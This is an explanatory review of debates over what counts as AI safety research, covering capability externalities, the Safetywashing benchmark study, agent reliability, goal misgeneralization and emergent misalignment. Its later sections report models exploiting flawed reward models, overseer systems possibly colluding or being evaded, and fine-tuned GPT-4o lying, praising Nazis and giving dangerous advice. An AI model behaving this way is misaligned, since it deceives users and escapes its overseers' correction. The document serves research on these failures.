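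The same example can illustrate Hendrycks's worry about self-deception. Suppose the people planning the second project have overestimated its safety benefit fivefold, and it actually provides 2 units. It is then the better choice only if X is below 1. A strict policy protects against errors of this size but rules out projects whose benefits would have far outweighed their drawbacks. How strict to be depends on how biased safety researchers are about their own work, and neither man offered evidence on that.

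Christiano expected that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. At 1%, progress that would have taken ten years arrives about five weeks sooner. He called this a rough argument from first principles, reasoning that even adding 10% more capability researchers might speed up progress by only about 3%.

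An average can hide one very harmful case, and the obvious candidate was ChatGPT. Later that month, Christiano defended his past work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano replied that the conversational design and easy public access mattered much more, and that a model trained on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He added that people had underestimated language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when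 GPT-4 came out.

The reply has some support from Altman, who said in the interview that the underlying model had been available to developers for about ten months before ChatGPT. This shifts much of the blame from the research to how OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without attracting much attention.

Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF without him, because it was becoming more useful. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the London AI safety company Conjecture, called this kind of reasoning dangerous, arguing that markets are not efficient and useful work can go undone for a long time. If others would soon have done the same work, its safety benefits would also have arrived soon, so the argument reduces a project's estimated benefit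 as well as its estimated harm. Christiano's case holds only if safety researchers needed the method early. He thought they did, and wanted a working version of the simple approach to study how it fails.

Hendrycks's line between general capability and commercial value is fairly clear for image classifiers, where one number represents general ability. It is less clear for assistants, because *Pragmatic AI Safety* lists helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities. Making an assistant follow instructions reliably in unfamiliar situations is out-of-distribution robustness work, but by that list it is also capability research.

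Christiano's position has the opposite problem of excluding very little on its own. He limited it in the post on RLHF, writing that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research and that each project needs an argument that it addresses important failures. The work he was most excited about included robustness when developers can't train on examples from deployment, or when they care about failures too rare to show up in the training data. That limit would include a test for rare, disastrous errors but exclude most attempts to gain a few points on ImageNet-C.

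Both men also left out some possible harms. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists Hendrycks's concern, that alignment work will advance capabilities more than safeguards, and adds that such work might give people a false sense of security. Hendrycks had deliberately excluded this second harm. He argued that critics could use it against any safety measure, and that safety engineers in other industries don't abandon safety measures because of it.

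### Rules that funders wrote

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with money from Open Philanthropy. Its call for proposals excluded work that would make systems safer mainly by raising their scores on ordinary performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on common tasks.

The NSF's rule resembles Hendrycks's condition, and some readers equated the two, but the rule is narrower. It concerns only how a project makes a system safer, not what else the project might do. A proposal to train a larger network and report that it performs better in fog would be out of scope, because the safety gain comes from general accuracy. A proposal for a tool that reveals how models work could be in scope even if capability researchers found the tool more useful than safety researchers did. The rule therefore prevents applicants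 from relabelling ordinary progress as safety research, but does little to prevent safety research from speeding up AI development.

For its fellowships, the Future of Life Institute defined AI existential safety research as analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and of the research that could reduce the risk. The definition also includes technical research that could, if successful, help bring that risk to extremely low levels. It sets no condition about accuracy or capabilities. Applicants have to connect their work to existential catastrophe, so a detector of unfamiliar X-rays would need a separate argument for that connection to qualify.

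### Overseers that must withstand optimisation

The best-known argument of that kind starts from the fact that developers increasingly use one AI system to train or supervise another. In RLHF, people compare a limited number of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model, so the main model can learn to exploit any mistake in the scoring.

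Suppose a reward model gives a top score to a terrible answer only once in 10,000 answers. If it scores ten ordinary answers, the chance of such a mistake is about 0.1%. If training explores 100,000 different answers, the chance of at least one is more than 99.99%, and training then rewards the main model for producing more answers like that one. Optimisation thus creates its own distributional shift, moving the main model's answers away from those that people rated and towards those the reward model gets wrong. Good average accuracy offers little protection against this, so it is mainly a problem of adversarial robustness, even without a human attacker.

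Hendrycks and Woodside gave an early version in 2022. They imagined one AI system pursuing a goal that another system specifies, such as a learned stand-in for human values. If the stand-in is hard to game, the easiest way for the first system to score highly may be to do what people actually want. Systems that monitor others for destructive behaviour also need to be hard to game. In 2023 the research nonprofit FAR AI developed the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on helper systems that rate or check a main system. FAR AI doubted that greater capability would make these helpers robust by default, since even programs that play Go better than any person have lost to strategies designed to exploit them.

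One objection is that a reward model's vulnerabilities may only make training less efficient. When the main model exploits a flaw, people can label the bad answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Robustness research would then save some human labelling, an expense companies already have good reason to cut.

The reply is that retraining depends on people noticing the flaw. They will notice if a chatbot starts repeating a phrase that the reward model happens to score highly, but they may not if the answer is a long program or a scientific argument that they can't check, which is when developers most need an automated overseer. Retraining comes after the mistake, so it doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible. Labelling also takes time and money, which gives a company in a race a reason to stop early. The objection is a good one for present chatbots, but it gets weaker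 as systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

A different objection is that overseers should be robust, but the methods that make them robust could do the same for the systems they oversee. Adversarial inputs are one of the few ways for people to test how a possibly deceptive system behaves under pressure, and perhaps to stop it. A general defense against such inputs would let that system harden itself too, which is a reason to prefer methods that protect a particular overseer, if such methods exist. Hendrycks and Woodside also recorded the criticism that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, in which case the overseer's resistance to attack would not matter.

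The overseer argument supports only some robustness research. It gives a strong reason to study attacks on reward models and monitors, some reason to study detectors that flag answers unlike any that people have rated, and much less reason to study whether a classifier trained on photographs can recognise embroidery. Hendrycks and Woodside defended image research on the grounds that attacks on images are the strongest available and therefore the hardest test of defences. They also reported the objection that little knowledge had passed between image and text research. Experience since then favours the objection. In a later comment collected in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, Hendrycks wrote that adversarial robustness had turned out to be "much more tractable" for language models, while progress on images remained extraordinarily slow.

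### Broader definitions

Other writers reject the idea that safety research must be separate from capabilities research or must concern extinction. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems, including adversarial robustness. They argue that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt such risks to resist safety measures in general.

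In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. This definition covers bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. They want people to judge each project on its merits without first deciding whether the harm it addresses is the right kind.

The table applies four of these definitions to work of the sort described so far. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

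| Work | Minimal capabilities externalities | NSF exclusion | Future of Life Institute | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger network that is more accurate on all images, including damaged ones | Fails | Excluded | Doesn't qualify without a link to catastrophe | Qualifies only if the aim is to reduce harm |
| Image distortions in training that help with paintings but not with ordinary photographs | Passes | Not excluded | Doesn't qualify without a link to catastrophe | Qualifies only if the aim is to reduce harm |
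| A better OOD detector for an existing medical classifier | Passes | Not excluded | Doesn't qualify without a link to catastrophe | Qualifies |
| A reward model that is harder to exploit | Passes if the main model doesn't become more capable in general | Not excluded | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The broad definition matches ordinary usage best. People outside the field would find it odd that preventing missed diagnoses has nothing to do with safety. Its weakness is that an aim is easy to state, and papers on OOD detection usually state one in their opening sentences. A funder who used only this definition would have trouble turning anyone away. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a definition of a field is not supposed to pick the best projects in it. Much medical research is of little value and is still medical research. That is right, but then calling robustness "safety research" in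 their sense does not settle whether a person worried about catastrophe should work on it.

Narrow definitions can also go wrong by requiring researchers to predict the outcome of their work before they begin. In *Defining Alignment Research* (2024), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubted definitions based on whether work helps safety more than capabilities, because the effects of basic research are hard to foresee. He preferred to look at what the research studies, in particular whether it concerns the worst ways a system might misbehave or how its thinking works. Research on adversarial robustness fits the first description, while research on average accuracy under shift does not.

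Hendrycks's approach avoids some of this difficulty, because anyone can measure whether a method raises accuracy on ImageNet. But that measures only the method's immediate effect on one model. A method affects the pace of AI mostly through other people, who may borrow the idea, turn it into a product or invest because of it. Christiano and Habryka disagreed widely about these effects for RLHF, even though it had already been published and sold. One estimated the harm at a few days, and the other at the equivalent of $10 billion.

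## Measuring whether safety benchmarks track capability, from 2024

Hendrycks had urged researchers to measure whether their work was separate from general progress instead of trusting intuition. In *Safetywashing* (2024), he, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and others, mostly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, did this for dozens of existing safety benchmarks. On about half of them, models that did better on general tasks also got better safety scores. A company could train a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*. The paper proposed defining AI safety research as work towards goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities.

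### How the study works

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores, with a row for each language model and a column for each capability benchmark. The main version covered 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and similar abilities. They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation. If the models average 60% on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 75% gets 1.5.

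*Principal component analysis* then reduces each model's 12 numbers to one. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*, and its value for a model is that model's capability score. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights would each be about 0.71, so a model with standardised results of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 1.4. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and they captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

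The last step compares rankings. The team set every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, ranked the models on safety and on capability, and calculated Spearman's correlation:

Correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

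Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team used ImageNet accuracy instead of the principal component for vision models, and accuracy on the same questions or images for calibration.

### Results for robustness and calibration

| Property | Test or measure | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
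| Robustness | ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier network) | | 97.9% |
| Robustness | ANLI (text that people wrote to fool earlier models) | 81.5% | |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and similar changes) | 65.5% | |
| Robustness | Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | | −41.8% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks built by a gradient-based method | −28.4% | |
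| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The gradient-based attack on images can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

ImageNet-A and the gradient-based attack both test adversarial robustness, but ImageNet-A scores track ordinary accuracy almost perfectly, while scores on the gradient-based attack tend to fall as accuracy rises. AdvGLUE's name can mislead in a similar way. The unaltered versions of its tasks had a 61.7% correlation with general ability, so adding typos and paraphrases did not separate the test from general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure each benchmark's correlation because plausible verbal arguments are a poor guide.

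"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" suggested that fixed collections of hard examples may be more open to safetywashing than attacks that respond to the model. That fits the image results better than the text results, because its jailbreaks were also fixed sets that attackers had prepared in advance rather than for each model. Another explanation is that ImageNet-A and ANLI reward a correct answer, which takes ability, while a jailbreak test rewards a refusal. A weak model may even look safer because it can't carry out the harmful request.

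The study measured out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness on images with a single benchmark, ImageNet-A. It did not include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or the WILDS datasets, where the earlier work had found more exceptions.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

The Brier score and RMS calibration error led to opposite conclusions about the same models. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the models differ so much in accuracy that it mostly determines their ranking.

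*Safetywashing* supports this explanation with a further test. Tuning each model's temperature removed much of its miscalibration, so the Brier score then reflected little except accuracy. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy rose from 95.5% to 99.9%, while the correlation for RMS error fell from 20.1% to −8.2%.

Whether calibration improves with capability depends on the measure. The choice matters less when researchers compare two calibration methods on one model. The paper accepts the Brier score for that purpose but objects to using it to rank different models.

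The low figure for RMS error is less certain than the high one for the Brier score. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation was 47.9%, above the study's limit for "low", and on medical questions it was 38.6%. With 26 models, a correlation of 20.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −20% to 55%. Eight of the 26 models came from one family, Qwen-1.5, so they are not fully independent observations.

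### Controlling for capability by custom or by design

Researchers can keep using a benchmark that tracks capability if they agree to hold capability fixed. Ren and colleagues doubted that such agreements last. Early research on image corruption used measures that controlled for general accuracy, such as the relative corruption error that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed in 2018. Later work shifted towards measures that track capability more closely, and Ren and colleagues cite OpenAI's CLIP as an example.

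Research on OOD detection has been better at controlling for capability. Researchers commonly compare detectors on the same network, so a higher score can't come from a better classifier. Ren and colleagues expected this practice to come under pressure too if a popular detection score rose with capability, since training a larger model would be an easy way to improve the score. They preferred measures with a built-in control for capability, such as RMS calibration error.

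The best evidence in "Safetywashing" that custom is an unreliable guide to which benchmarks measure safety comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. Others supply the missing information, and the test's creators included them for comparison. Results on the questions with enough information had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, against −37.3% for those without. According to the paper, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the questions with enough information as a safety measure.

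Metrics that control for accuracy on clean data, such as relative corruption error and effective robustness, can mislead. If a change to training raises a network's error on clean images but leaves its error on foggy ones unchanged, its relative corruption error improves even though the network has become worse. Researchers therefore need to report the raw errors as well.

### What a correlation across models leaves open

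The two striking image results come from different groups of networks. Ren and colleagues tested ImageNet-A on 63 networks without adversarial training, and the gradient-based attack on 64 networks, nearly all with it. Fifty-two of those 64 are versions of just four designs, which their developers trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training makes a network more resistant and less accurate on ordinary photographs. That alone can produce a negative correlation, as an invented example shows:

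| Network | Strength of adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak | 70% | 5% |
| Small | Strong | 50% | 30% |
| Large | Weak | 76% | 8% |
| Large | Strong | 60% | 38% |

At either strength, the large network is better on both measures, yet the correlation across all four networks is −60%. The real figure of −41.8% is good evidence that high accuracy alone doesn't make a network resistant to attack. It is not evidence that a larger network with the same adversarial training would be no more resistant.

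Correlations also can't show what caused an improvement. If researchers invented a training method that made models robust, every company adopted it, and larger models benefited most, robustness would rise with capability, but only because of the method. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by the same researchers, calls it ideal to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A high correlation could therefore mean either that the robustness research was unnecessary or that it had succeeded.

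This ambiguity matters less when the study is used to choose future projects than when it is used to judge past research. Someone choosing a project wants to know whether larger models will fix the problem anyway, and the reason they would matters little. Judging what earlier robustness research achieved requires comparing models with and without its methods. *Safetywashing* itself cites the work on AugMix and ImageNet-R as progress in robustness that did not necessarily raise general capabilities.

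Even as a forecast, a rank correlation is incomplete because it ignores the size of the improvement. If the weakest model scores 90.0% on a safety test, the strongest scores 90.5%, and the others fall between them in order of capability, the correlation is 100%. But half a point is too small to present as a breakthrough, and larger models might never close the remaining gap. A reader of the summary raised a related point, that the spread of scores also matters. The summary adds that correlations can change as models improve. For example, results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models.

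A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68% used only isolated, single-turn exchanges. A safety test can also seem separate from capability because it depends on a less typical ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis by Burnham in which the second principal component of benchmark results reflected strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A safety test that mostly required coding could therefore look partly independent of the first component without measuring anything about safety.

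The study left out anomaly detection, which includes OOD detection, on the grounds that the area lacked well-established benchmarks. This reason is debatable, because OpenOOD had existed since 2022 and the paper cites a later version of it. The estimate that about half of safety benchmarks track capability therefore excludes one of the largest bodies of research on distributional shift.

### Later tests of the same idea

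Later studies support using a single capability score as a first approximation. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among leading models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as tests of the same ability did.

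They also confirmed the warning about BBQ, a bias benchmark. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. BBQ was often the only bias benchmark that companies reported when they released a model.

However, Desai and colleagues found that tests described as measuring the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. They suggest that the tests' designers may understand the property in different ways. If so, a low capability correlation for one "calibration" or "robustness" benchmark doesn't show that other benchmarks with the same label also have a low correlation.

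*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. One factor was how strictly a model refuses requests. Benchmarks of harmful requests were at one end of this factor, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models also refuse harmless requests, was at the other. A model can therefore rank higher on the harmful-request benchmarks by refusing more of everything, which is another reason for caution about the negative correlations for jailbreaks.

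Wang, Han and colleagues studied the same question for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). In R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The link with capability again depended on the measure. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, the benchmark's main measure, and 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe.

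F1 is also flawed here because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. F1 combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1.

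Wang and colleagues also show how unstable these correlations are in small samples. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a test of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. *Safetywashing* uses a larger sample of 26 chat models, but that is still too few to estimate its moderate correlations precisely.

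Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) examined how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and reported a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by LMArena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, and found a 62.1% correlation with capability.

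### Whether the reliability of agents has kept pace

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to define reliability separately from accuracy, then measured both across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved only slightly.

One part of their measure is consistency. They ran each task five times, took the share of successes p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency would approach 0.04 with enough runs. A user can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first agent, but the second could fail on any task. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models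 were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

The robustness part is closer to research on distributional shift. Its score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions with typos and abbreviations, renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail. Most models handled new formats and failing tools well. They differed much more on reworded instructions, especially in GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks such as web research.

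Recent models were better calibrated, but a user also needs an agent to give higher confidence to the tasks it completes correctly than to those it fails. Recent models were generally better at this in the study's simulation of airline customer service, but not on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest were worse. On such tasks, a user would know roughly how many answers to distrust but not which ones.

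The slow progress is weak evidence that robustness to distributional shift has lagged behind capability, since much of the problem appears even when the inputs haven't changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes research on distributional shift and OOD detection, which concerns changed inputs, from consistency, which concerns repeated runs on identical inputs.

The trend also depends on how the Princeton team combined its measures. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and predictability is based on the Brier score. If the Brier score mostly follows accuracy across models, that third of the index should have risen as models became more capable, which makes the small overall gain more notable. However, two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum and had little room to rise.

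Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current models are far from infallible. They accept that a separate measure would be unnecessary for an agent capable enough never to fail. Their evidence is narrow because they used only two benchmarks and ran the agents in one way on each. The airline simulation had only 26 tasks left after they removed those with errors.

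A single index may also hide differences among the measures it combines. In tests of coding agents, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that variation in the number of steps an agent took correlated only weakly (0.14) with variation in its commands, and not at all with variation in the code it finally submitted.

The apparent size of the gap between capability and reliability depends partly on how capability is defined. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research tasks, describes a "capability-reliability gap" because its agent beat the supplied baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. The gap was wide if capability means the best result an agent can reach, but if it means the typical result, the agent was not very capable at those tasks.

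Experiments that change one thing while keeping the model fixed avoid some of these problems. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) added instructions and blocked certain actions at points where agents had previously gone wrong, without retraining the model. On 87 tasks, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed in both of two attempts rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, while the share it completed at least once changed by only 1.2 points. This is evidence that reliability can improve separately from capability, and it is more direct than any correlation, though rules based on past failures may help less with new kinds of task.

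Agarwal and Jain, who work at the company Failproof AI, also report that a cheaper model with their rules did better than Sol without them on 14 tasks, at about half the cost. Their work would pass a test of separation from capability, but customers would still have good reason to pay for it. A capability correlation indicates whether a property tends to improve as models do. It doesn't answer Critch's question of whether companies would do the work anyway.

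## Trained behaviour that fails in new situations, 2021 to 2026

Robustness benchmarks measure whether a model still answers correctly when its inputs change. From 2021, researchers also asked whether a system that stays capable in a new setting still does what its training rewarded. Researchers later asked the same about safety training, which can produce good behaviour in the situations it covers and fail elsewhere.

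### A capable agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. A 2023 paper, *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

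During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The lava-world agents of 2017 failed in the more familiar way, by losing their competence.

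An agent's behaviour may not show which goal it has learned, because the same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to find the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

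The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing a goal and one in which it follows fixed reactions without a goal. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low and the first explanation is more likely. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, against 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

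An ordinary accuracy benchmark would not detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal. On new levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs right earn the same score. Moving the coin lowers the score of the agent that runs right, but an incompetent agent could score just as low. If two agents each collect 60% of the moved coins, the benchmark ranks them equally, even if one dies on the remaining levels and the other runs past the coin to the end. Making the one that runs past the coin more capable might only make it better at reaching the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent only risks accidents.

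Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze experiment, however, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on the corner until the cheese's possible positions covered a fairly large area.

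These repairs also require developers to know which coincidence to remove from training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

### Why the data cannot settle the rule

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe the general problem with an invented word, "saferous", which means "safe while condition E holds, dangerous otherwise". If E holds throughout training but not in deployment, every safe answer in the training data is also a saferous answer, so the same training could produce a system that is always safe or one that becomes dangerous as soon as E stops holding. In CoinRun, E is the coin being at the right-hand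 end of the level.

A small numerical example from the paper makes the ambiguity exact. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But the rule

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19

also fits all three observations, and it returns 9 for 0. In total 19¹⁶ functions fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer any answer. A learner needs an *inductive bias*, a prior preference for some rules over others. Pointing out that a preference worked on earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because expecting it to work on the next one is also a guess beyond the data.

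The argument doesn't show that a saferous system is as likely as a safe one, because it counts every possible rule equally and real learners don't. A preference for simple rules would often favour "safe" over a rule with an arbitrary exception. In CoinRun, however, running right seems to have been easier to learn than finding the coin, so the same kind of preference favoured the wrong rule. Adding examples in which E is false eliminates one saferous rule but leaves those that depend on conditions nobody thought to vary.

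Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether an ideal predictor with the same information as the failing model would make the same mistake. Their example is a classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them. If the ideal predictor would do better, a better algorithm might help. If it would make the same mistake, the developers need to supply whatever information leads people to a different answer.

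### Narrow training with broad effects

In CoinRun, the new situation still resembled the old one. A stranger case came in 2025, when Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and no warnings. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is known as *emergent misalignment*.

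According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The result for educational code suggests that the flawed code itself mattered less than what supplying it unasked implied about the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a numerical reward contains far less information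 than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training drew on something already in the model.

To find it, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

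In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the origin of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds evidence of a common mechanism, reporting that three of the five attention heads (components that pass information between words) most closely linked to misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned version.

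On this account, emergent misalignment is another case of training data that fit several rules. Bad car advice fits both a model that is bad at cars and one that is playing a malicious character. Pretraining has already given the model many examples of malicious characters, so further training can easily make it act like one.

### How common the effect is

The first reports made emergent misalignment look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study's rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers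 in a model.

In one set of training experiments, misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

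In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a more careful benchmark called EMERGE. It measures eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and removes test questions from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. Most of the bad datasets have a matching version with the same questions and good answers, so researchers can separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general. The benchmark measures capability separately.

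EMERGE reports how much a behaviour increased after fine-tuning as a share of the possible increase, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the behaviour's rate before fine-tuning and r′ is its rate afterwards. A rise in deception from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, while a rise from 0% to 10% counts as 0.10. Eight open models' average scores across behaviours and 13 datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven points of general capability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's score may be weak evidence about its values, since the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

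EMERGE found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. All of EMERGE's models had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so it could not test for a threshold at 200 billion. But it found clear effects in several smaller models, so small models are not necessarily safe.

The usual questions can also miss a change. In EMERGE, models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Other findings depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could reverse the damage almost immediately, then traced most of this speed to differences in answer length.

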